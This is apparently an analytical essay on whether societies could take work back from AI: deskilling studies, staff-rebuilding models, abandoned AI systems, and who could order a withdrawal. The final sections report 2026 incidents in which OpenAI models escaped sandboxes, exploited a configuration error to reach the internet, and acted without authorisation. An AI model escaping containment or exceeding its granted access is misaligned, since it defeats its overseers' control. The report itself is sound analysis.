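Skills fade at different rates. *The enrichment paradox* cites research on airline pilots who had relied on autopilots for years. They could still handle the controls well, but 38% failed basic tests of whether they knew what the aircraft was doing. A short trial without the autopilot could therefore be misleading about how much skill the pilots had kept.

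The ability to judge results may matter first, because an office that can't judge the AI's decisions won't know when to take the work back. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews evidence on this from medicine. In an independent test, one hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The staff who used it every day had not noticed how poorly it was working. In another study, wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors even though they had taken a course in using AI.

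Doctors can also fail to recognise good advice. In a randomised trial with written cases, doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is one small piece of evidence, and written cases are easier for a language model than real patients. But it suggests that taking some functions back from AI would mean returning to a worse method, even if people had lost no skill.

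The human method can also take much more labour. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with 105,934 women, AI support cut doctors' reading work by 44.2% compared with the standard method, in which two doctors read each scan. Doctors with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. A clinic that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload would have 79% more reading to do if it went back ($1/(1-0.442) \approx 1.79$), and it would find fewer cancers.

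Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that governments face the same problem when they cut staff to save money. Each cut makes the delegation harder to reverse, even if the AI performs badly or the public turns against it. They call this "failure by success", because the savings come first and the dependence shows later. In a survey experiment in Britain, people trusted the government more when they read that AI had made its services more efficient, but felt they had less control. When the description instead emphasised a problem such as irreversible dependence, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measured opinions, not how much capacity any government has lost, but it suggests that voters would object to the loss if somebody told them about it.

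### How long it takes to rebuild a staff

Suppose an office has 1,000 trained people when it delegates their work to AI. It stops hiring, and 8% of the remaining staff leave each year. After $t$ years it has

$$N(t) = 1000 \times 0.92^{t}$$

people left, which is 434 after 10 years and 82 after 30. The office then decides to take the work back. Each person can train one recruit every two years, so the staff doubles every two years as long as nobody leaves.

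| Years without hiring | Staff left | Years to get back above 1,000 | The same, if 8% a year keep leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 434 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 189 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 | 36 | 10 | 14 |

If nobody leaves during the rebuilding, a society could recover in eight years even after thirty years without hiring. Each extra decade without hiring adds only two years to the recovery, because recruits soon become trainers.

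But the example is too optimistic. After 30 years without hiring, most of the 82 remaining employees would be close to retirement, and they may have spent those decades approving the AI's decisions instead of making their own. All of them once knew how to do the job, but perhaps far fewer than 82 could teach it.

A large office also contains small specialisms. If five people understand a particular kind of claim, and each has the same independent chance of leaving as everyone else, the probability that all five have left after 10 years is $(1-0.434)^5$, or about 6%. After 30 years it is 65%. An office can therefore keep enough trainers overall and still lose the only people who could teach some part of the work. It then has to find an expert elsewhere or work the method out again from the written procedures.

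The amount of work may also have grown. If AI is cheap enough for the office to handle 20 times as many claims, it will need 20,000 people to handle them all without AI. At the same doubling rate, an office with 434 people could train that many in 12 years, but it would have to find and pay them, and a firm whose competitors kept using AI might go bankrupt first. Some tasks are beyond people at any staffing level, such as checking every card payment in the moment before it goes through. The office could still take back part of the work, for instance by having people decide only the claims that applicants appeal.

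*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* simulates institutions losing the capacity to recover after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a public register for contesting decisions. These dates depend on assumed rates, not data. In the staffing example, the office still has between 189 and 286 people after 15 to 20 years and could rebuild within six years. If recovery is impossible by then, the reason is probably cost, as the paper argues.

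### Do people lose skill after using AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez. This is a drop of about a fifth after roughly three months with AI. If it is typical, people's skill at working without AI declines much faster than the staffing example assumes.

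However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the clinics. Sánchez concludes that studies like this one do not establish how large or lasting the loss is, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution.

A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory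 test.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI. Their unadjusted rate was also higher after they stopped using it than before they started, partly because the doctors with the best rates did most of the later examinations. After allowing for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change from the first phase to the last (odds ratio 1.03). They had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep the improvement, but this did not happen.

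The Norwegian trial only just excludes a loss as large as the Polish one. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, while the ratio for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A fall from 28% to about 23% would still be compatible with the trial's data. The two studies also measured slightly different things.

The experienced Norwegian doctors got no detectable benefit from the AI, so they may hardly have relied on it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool they mostly ignore. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which makes the result for that group less certain. The Norwegian trial is still the better designed of the two, because the researchers planned all three phases in advance, including the withdrawal of the AI. However, it also had no comparison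 group of doctors who never used AI. The trial makes rapid deskilling look less likely, at least when doctors still steer the camera and look at the screen themselves. Neither study covers doctors who have handed over the whole examination, or who have used AI for ten years.

Relying on AI may do more harm to learning a skill than to keeping one. *The enrichment paradox* also describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students had unrestricted use of GPT-4 over four 90-minute sessions. They then scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had never had access, probably because they had learned less to begin with rather than because they had forgotten anything. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such drop. For an office trying to rebuild its staff, the experiment suggests that recruits who let AI do their exercises may learn less, but that AI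 designed for teaching could help train them.

### The enrichment paradox model

The authors of *The enrichment paradox* try to combine such findings into one theory. Human capability $H$ grows with practice and shrinks as people delegate a larger share $D$ of their tasks. A second equation describes how much they delegate:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H) + \delta \bar{D}\right]$$

$K$ is the AI's capability, on the same 0-to-1 scale as $H$. People delegate more if the AI is better than they are, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy one another, so delegation rises with average delegation $\bar{D}$, and $\delta$ measures this social pressure.

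Under these equations, delegating a task reduces people's skill, which widens the gap between $K$ and $H$ and gives them more reason to delegate. When $K$ is below 1, the model has two stable outcomes. In one, people delegate nothing and keep their full skill, and in the other they delegate everything and lose all of it. Where they start determines which outcome they reach.

The name refers to the model's main prediction, that a better AI can suddenly leave people much less capable. In the paper's simulation, 100 people each begin with a skill of about 0.8. Their average skill stays above 0.80 if $K$ is below 0.80, but it ends at 0.59 when $K$ is 0.85, 0.16 when $K$ is 0.90, and 0.05 when $K$ is 0.95. The paper puts the threshold at about 0.85, and it stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when the other assumptions change.

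The number 0.85 depends a good deal on the simulation's setup. In the equations alone, the state of full skill becomes unstable only when $K$ reaches 1. The simulation adds random variation, which pushes some people into dependence at a lower $K$. The starting skill may matter too, because everyone begins at about 0.8, so an AI with $K$ above 0.8 is better than the average person from the first step.

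The paper also estimates $K$ for real systems by dividing an AI's test score by an expert's. By this method, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. But three of the four tests used are exams, such as the American bar exam, and a high mark does not mean a law firm could delegate its cases to the AI. The paper calls these estimates upper bounds.

#### How far the data support it

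To estimate how fast people forget, the authors took one result from each of four fields and calculated the rate $\beta$ that would produce it:

$$\beta = \frac{-\ln(1 - \text{decline})}{t}$$

For the Polish doctors, a 21% decline over 12 weeks gives $\beta = 0.02$ per week. With one observation and one unknown, the formula will fit any result, so the fit is not evidence for the model. The inputs are also questionable, because the students' 17% lower score counts as forgetting, and 38% of pilots failing a test counts as a fall of about 38% in the average pilot's skill. At 0.02 per week, doctors would lose half their skill in 35 weeks of using AI, which is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian trial.

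A larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet access as the measure of delegation. The model has only three parameters and accounts for 95% of the variation in 102 scores. But internet access is a poor measure of how much thinking pupils delegate, and scores may have fallen for many other reasons, including the pandemic and changes to the curriculum. The paper accepts that this test cannot establish causation. It also says that the data support its forgetting rates but not the threshold, which it calls a hypothesis.

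The model's most alarming claim is about recovery. The paper says that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI, and its supplement gives about 2,000 time units to get from no skill to half of full capability. Solving the paper's own equation with its own values (a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a starting capacity $\varepsilon$ of 0.01) gives a very different answer:

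$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx 92$$

Elsewhere the paper gives recovery times of 28 to 78 units. The figure of 2,000 equals $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they did at the start. In the model they learn faster as they improve, much as the office in the staffing example grows faster once it has more trainers. Recovery could still take too long to be useful, but the equation gives no reason to expect it to take centuries.

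#### The practice remedy

If people lose skill because they stop practising, the obvious remedy is to make them practise. A simulation with $K$ at 0.9 tested rules that require people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI.

| Share of tasks without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper emphasises that one day a week without AI preserves 92% more skill than no rule, but very little skill remains without a rule. Even with one day a week, people who started at 0.8 end at 0.305, a loss of more than half. Only the 40% rule, or two days a week without AI, keeps them above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient, and that would be expensive for most employers.

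Unreliable AI also helps preserve skill, because each failure forces people to do the work themselves. Skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Planned practice seems better than relying on breakdowns, since an office can schedule it for a quiet week. The FAA similarly recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

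People who delegate one skill to AI might use the time to improve another. In a test of this idea with two skills, total capability rose slightly as long as the AI could do only one of them, but people lost both skills once the AI could do both. Even while the benefit lasts, it does not help anyone take back the skill they gave up, so a society can become more productive while becoming less able to reverse the delegation.

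The exact percentages should carry little weight, but the general advice to practise is sensible even if the model is wrong. A small group that does the work regularly may also be more useful than a whole staff that practises occasionally. In the staffing example, an office that always kept 100 active experts could grow back to more than 1,000 people in eight years, no matter how long it had used AI.

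### Why people may stop checking

Keeping experts costs money, and so does checking what an AI produces. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models the decision to check as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does best by acting selfishly but everyone would do better if nobody did. Imagine two analysts who both use AI to write reports. Each can check the results carefully or pass them on unchecked. The numbers are only illustrative:

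| | The other checks | The other does not check |
|---|---|---|
| You check | 3 | 1 |
| You do not check | 4 | 2 |

Each analyst gets one more point by not checking, whatever the other does, because they can produce more reports in the same time. If neither checks, each gets 2 points instead of 3. If a whole profession stops checking, errors spread from one report to the next, and people lose the ability to notice them.

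Hila extends Arthur's model of lock-in to show how this can become permanent. The benefit of delegating to AI is

$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + rn$$

where $n$ is the number of people who delegate, $P$ the quality of the results, $C$ the effort they take, and $r$ the gain from doing what others do. In Arthur's version, the only effect of more users is to make a technology more attractive. Here the quality $P$ eventually falls as more people delegate, because unchecked errors accumulate.

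Suppose 100 people work in a field and $r$ is 0.1. Before adding the gain from other users, delegating is worth 8 to the first person who tries it, and careful work is worth 6. Once everyone delegates, the errors have cut the value of delegating from 8 to 4, but the gain from other users adds 10, so each person gets 14. If they all worked carefully, each would get 16. But nobody goes back, because anyone who returned to careful work alone would get only about 6.

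Hila has no data. Whether the dilemma exists depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. A structural engineer whose building might collapse has a strong reason to check the calculations, whatever other engineers do. The dilemma is more likely where errors are hard to trace or someone else bears the consequences, as might happen with a report that few people read closely.

Hila does not think full lock-in is inevitable. Some people may go on checking because they want to understand their work or distrust the AI, and colleagues who discuss how to use it can hold one another to a standard. Institutions can also change the incentives by requiring audits or penalising people who hide their use of AI. Even a few people who keep checking are important for reversibility, because they could train the others.

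### AI systems that organisations have already dropped

Organisations have withdrawn many AI systems that were already in use. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 controversies involving AI and algorithms, and found 91 cases of abandoned AI systems between 2016 and 2025. In 77 of them, the system was already in operation. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 cases, and poor performance contributed to 23. Public criticism was a factor in about half.

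These cases show that AI systems can be withdrawn after they are deployed. But they come from a database of controversies, so they involve the systems people objected to most. They also do not show whether an organisation can withdraw a system it has come to depend on, because Chappidi and Singh did not record how long each system had been in use, whether the organisation had dismissed the people who used to do the work, or who did it afterwards.

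The examples suggest that dependence on the retired technologies varied a good deal. Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a research language model, citing the cost of running it, and it seems unlikely that anyone depended on it. Italy's government abandoned its teacher-assignment algorithm, which an audit called "bombastic, redundant and non-maintenance-oriented". Somebody still had to assign teachers to schools, so this case is closer to taking a function back, though officials had presumably done the job without the algorithm not long before.

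Many apparent withdrawals did not last or were only partial. Chappidi and Singh excluded 52 further cases, some because the organisation had only changed the system or had brought it back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the software. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Software may be easier to bring back into use than a nuclear plant, because a stored copy does not corrode.

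Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI and collected 12 more abandoned projects, most of which never reached users. One that did was a chatbot that helped people apply for public assistance, and the respondent who reported it said the organisation might try again if its employees had more time. Other respondents said their organisation had found it cheaper or easier to have someone else develop the system, so abandoning those projects did not necessarily give the work back to people.

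The clearest examples of work returning to people are probably the companies Morrison describes, which replaced staff with AI and then hired again. Chappidi and Singh mention that the payments company Klarna backtracked on its AI-first policy. Companies that rehire this early can still find people who know the job, so they are weak evidence about a whole industry that delegated the same work long ago. The oldest of the 91 abandoned systems dates from about 2016, so hardly any of these organisations can have gone even ten years, the shortest gap in the staffing example, without hiring people for the work.

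## Who could order and enforce a withdrawal from AI?

Even a society with enough trained people to take work back from AI might not do so unless somebody ordered it. In each of the earlier retirements, somebody could give that order. The EPA restricted lead, governments agreed on a treaty against CFCs, an Amsterdam court withdrew the approval of the Nedap machines, and two airlines grounded Concorde.

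Legislatures, courts and regulators have the authority to restrict AI today, but ordering the withdrawal of a technology is not always enough. Brazil's asbestos mine was still exporting eight years after the country's Supreme Court ruled against it, and Georgia's legislators postponed their own ban on counting votes by QR code. Whether these institutions could carry out a withdrawal from AI depends on what they tried to withdraw, what their rivals did, and how much they relied on AI themselves.

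### Risks that societies control well

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article from around 2016, environmental law professor Parson asks why societies have so often escaped Collingridge's dilemma. To manage a risk, a society has to know what causes it and have the legal, political and administrative capacity to act. Parson compares past cases by how well they met these two conditions.

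Societies have managed new technologies well when the harm is familiar, such as when a new engine emits an old pollutant. They have also managed civil aviation and nuclear power well, although serious failures there are rare and hard to predict, because competent organisations run a limited number of facilities or standardised machines with several layers of protection. Dangerous scientific research has been fairly easy to control too, because governments fund much of it and can stop paying. The US did this with experiments meant to make lethal flu viruses spread more easily between mammals.

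Control has been harder when scientists discovered a new kind of harm, as with CFCs, or when the harm depended on how people used a technology, as with smartphones. Parson also lists technologies that are "diffuse, labile, and hard to define", including AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each of these names covers many activities with different risks, so a law written around the name may restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Developers can also avoid such a law by making small changes, as researchers easily did with early attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

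Parson says his groups are not a taxonomy, and he picked the cases to illustrate them, so they cannot show how likely control is to succeed. CFCs are in one of his difficult groups, yet governments retired them, so "difficult" seems to mean slow and contentious rather than impossible. Treating AI as one technology also risks the mistake he describes, because parts of it resemble his successful cases. A large data centre, for instance, is a facility run by a technically competent company, much like a nuclear power station.

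### Four possible targets

A government could aim its order at chips and data centres, frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), open-weight models, or the AI inside ordinary services such as insurance and recruitment. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can copy and run the models. The table rates each target, by judgement rather than measurement, on five conditions that made earlier retirements easier.

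| Condition | Chips and data centres | Frontier models | Open-weight models already copied | AI in ordinary services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | Yes | Mostly | Until someone modifies it | No |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No, anyone can copy it | No |
| Detectable use | At large sites | Through the developer | Rarely | Mostly through inspection |
| Bearable cost of acting alone | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Depends on the service |
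| Decision-makers who can do without it | So far | So far | So far | Less and less, if officials use it too |

Chips and data centres are the easiest to find. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for shut-off switches built into chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres. They point out that hardly anyone keeps dozens of top AI chips in a garage, so most people would not notice the controls.

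In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, and that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. This is a good objection to a plan that has to stop every dangerous training run, but a weaker one to a withdrawal, because running AI for a whole economy takes far more hardware than training one model in secret. The hardware needed to serve an economy may shrink too.

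Shutting down a data centre is also a crude way to retire AI, since it would stop every service that depends on it, even if people had no fallback. A government could instead reduce the permitted computing capacity in steps, as the EPA did with lead in petrol.

A withdrawal order could reach frontier models almost as easily, because a few companies run most of them on computers they control and can cut off customers remotely. But customers can move to a competitor's model, so withdrawing one model would achieve little. A rule covering all frontier models would have to define "frontier", and the definition would go out of date as ordinary models improved.

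Open-weight models are much harder to withdraw. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can control how far such a model spreads after release. A ban on new releases would leave existing copies in place, just as Britain's asbestos ban left existing asbestos. Running a copy also releases no gas that a foreign laboratory could measure to detect its use.

A government does not have to find every copy of a model to end a society's reliance on AI. It could forbid banks, hospitals and public offices to use the models, and most would probably obey, because inspectors visit them and they could lose their licences or budgets. A hobbyist who kept a copy at home might be dangerous for other reasons, but would not stop a welfare office from giving decisions back to its staff.

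With ordinary services, the hardest part is writing the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression. A ban on AI would have to include regression to cover most of them, but it would then also cover a lot of ordinary insurance mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance as high-risk, because its uses of AI range from making decisions about people to reading text from scanned forms.

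It may be easier to regulate a function, such as voting, than the technology that performs it. When Germany's constitutional court ruled on voting machines, it specified what citizens must be able to check, so it did not have to define a computer. A parliament could similarly require a named official to make every decision to refuse a benefit and be able to explain it.

However, the official might just sign whatever the AI recommended. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most systems where a person has to approve every decision, either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses to a less safe competitor without that step. Inspectors could test for rubber-stamping by giving officials a sample of old cases to decide without the AI.

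### The cost of acting alone

A country that withdraws from AI avoids some harm, $h$, and gives up some value, $v$. If its rivals keep using AI, it may also lose trade, investment or military strength. Call this extra loss $k$ if all rivals keep AI, and suppose it shrinks in proportion as a share $m$ of them withdraw. The country's net benefit is then

$$B = h - v - k(1-m)$$

Suppose $h$ is 8, $v$ is 5 and $k$ is 6. A country that withdraws alone loses 3, but if every country withdraws, each gains 3. A country breaks even by withdrawing when half of its rivals have withdrawn, and gains when more than half have. Someone therefore has to persuade or pay the first countries to withdraw. The Montreal Protocol made this easier for CFCs by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. If the harm crosses borders, as it did with CFCs, each country has another reason to wait, because it benefits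 from other countries' withdrawal even if it doesn't withdraw itself.

For voting machines, $k$ was close to zero. People who think AI is different expect $k$ to be large, because firms and states that keep AI will outcompete those that give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition is easier to manage than this argument assumes. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, since other people bore the cost. They stopped when regulation made them pay.

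Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo, partly because Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They see no obvious reason for countries to race either, because a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

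These examples are good evidence that governments can make companies use a technology more safely, but weaker evidence about withdrawal, because the steamboats kept running. A company keeps most of the benefit of AI if it has to make the AI safer, but loses all of it if it has to give AI up. A government can keep its firms from losing out to domestic competitors by imposing the rule on all of them at once, as the EPA did with refiners, but it cannot impose the rule on foreign competitors.

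Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went differently. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, harm was hard to trace to any one product, and regulators were slow. They also leave out military AI, where a country would probably lose the most by acting alone. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. A government that believes this will estimate $k$ to be very high, whether or not it is right.

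### Decision-makers who depend on AI

AI could weaken the institutions that would have to order its removal, a worry that Kulveit and colleagues develop in their account of gradual disempowerment. This worry is more distinctive to AI than competition, which refiners and chemical companies also faced.

Parson describes how harmful technologies normally come under control. Advocates of control tend to lose the early arguments. As use grows, the harm becomes easier to demonstrate, and as engineers improve the remedies, it becomes easier to argue that control is affordable. But he says this pattern counts as a success only if nothing in nature collapses or changes irreversibly in the meantime. With AI, the government's own capacity might decline while the evidence accumulates. A ministry that used AI to forecast the effects of giving up AI would be relying on the system it was thinking of removing,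 and perhaps on the company that sold it.

A shutdown order could fail because people depend on the AI, even if the switch worked. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence, distributed systems and the difficulty of detecting the problem as reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough. They also caution that a widening gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them does not prove that control has become inadequate, because the existing safeguards may still have a margin.

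#### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control. They think a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI should do, auditing it, monitoring it and stopping it when something goes wrong. Automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and American regulators afterwards introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will encourage this kind of control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

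Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that societies will have time to adapt, because organisations change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now more than two years old. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators might act too late if people adopted AI quickly for important tasks, so they recommend watching the rate of adoption.

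Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing about supervising AI than about doing without it. A circuit breaker pauses trading until the same computers start again, so nobody has to bring back human floor traders. A society could have excellent circuit breakers and auditors and still be unable to take work back from AI if too few people remembered how to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that it wouldn't need to take the work back, and they may be right if supervision works as well as they expect.

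#### Resistance and its opponents

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that might slow or stop the process. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks such resistance could grow because many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

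He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. This makes the "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely, since it would have to happen under all these systems. A country that withdrew early could influence others, as Ireland did with voting machines.

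But Jedlička also predicts resistance to a withdrawal. AI companies' employees, firms that build on AI services and operators of AI infrastructure would depend on AI for income. He imagines them joining AI entrepreneurs in a wealthy "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends the technology. People who rely on AI for company or care may also become attached to it, which did not happen with tetraethyl lead.

His critique is therefore a reason to think the future is less predictable, but not that reversal is likely. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of power. If both are right, organised resistance is most likely to succeed while employers still depend on the people resisting.

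### Halting development without withdrawing AI

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments can stop companies from building it. They point out that American companies are not allowed to enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every US state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. They think the US regulates housing, medicine and nuclear power far too much, but they take this as proof that societies can hold technology back when they want to.

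Yudkowsky and Soares propose halting only research on more advanced AI, leaving ChatGPT, self-driving cars and other existing products alone. Governments would need a way to verify that nobody was using chips to develop more capable systems, and better verification would let more ordinary uses continue. They admit that shut-off switches would not solve the problem on their own, because there may be no warning before a disaster.

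The proposal is more practical because it leaves existing products alone, so nobody has to give up a tool they rely on. For the same reason, it does not address reversal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to keep finding ways to fit ChatGPT into their lives and the economy during the halt. Offices could keep replacing staff with the models they already had, so dependence on AI could grow even if the halt were perfectly enforced.

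### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company halted training again. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. By then it had barred its frontier models from accessing the internet during training.

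The pauses suggest that a developer can stop its own work quickly. Like Concorde's operators, who could ground the aircraft themselves, OpenAI did not have to wait for a new law. But its control over its systems was incomplete. When OpenAI set teams of agents to test its defences, some found unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no easy route that agents could use without its monitors noticing. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

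The September pause covered training, evaluation and OpenAI's internal use of its most advanced models. Hospitals, banks and ministries did not have to find another way to do their work, so the pause could not show whether they were able to. A large organisation could provide a better test by switching off, for several weeks, an AI service it uses every day and recording how much work its staff completed and how many mistakes they made.

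Some people in the industry want longer slowdowns. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, which would help with the problem of acting alone.

A slowdown would be very different from a withdrawal. The policy writer Dean Ball signed a letter in favour of "pacing" AI development. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.
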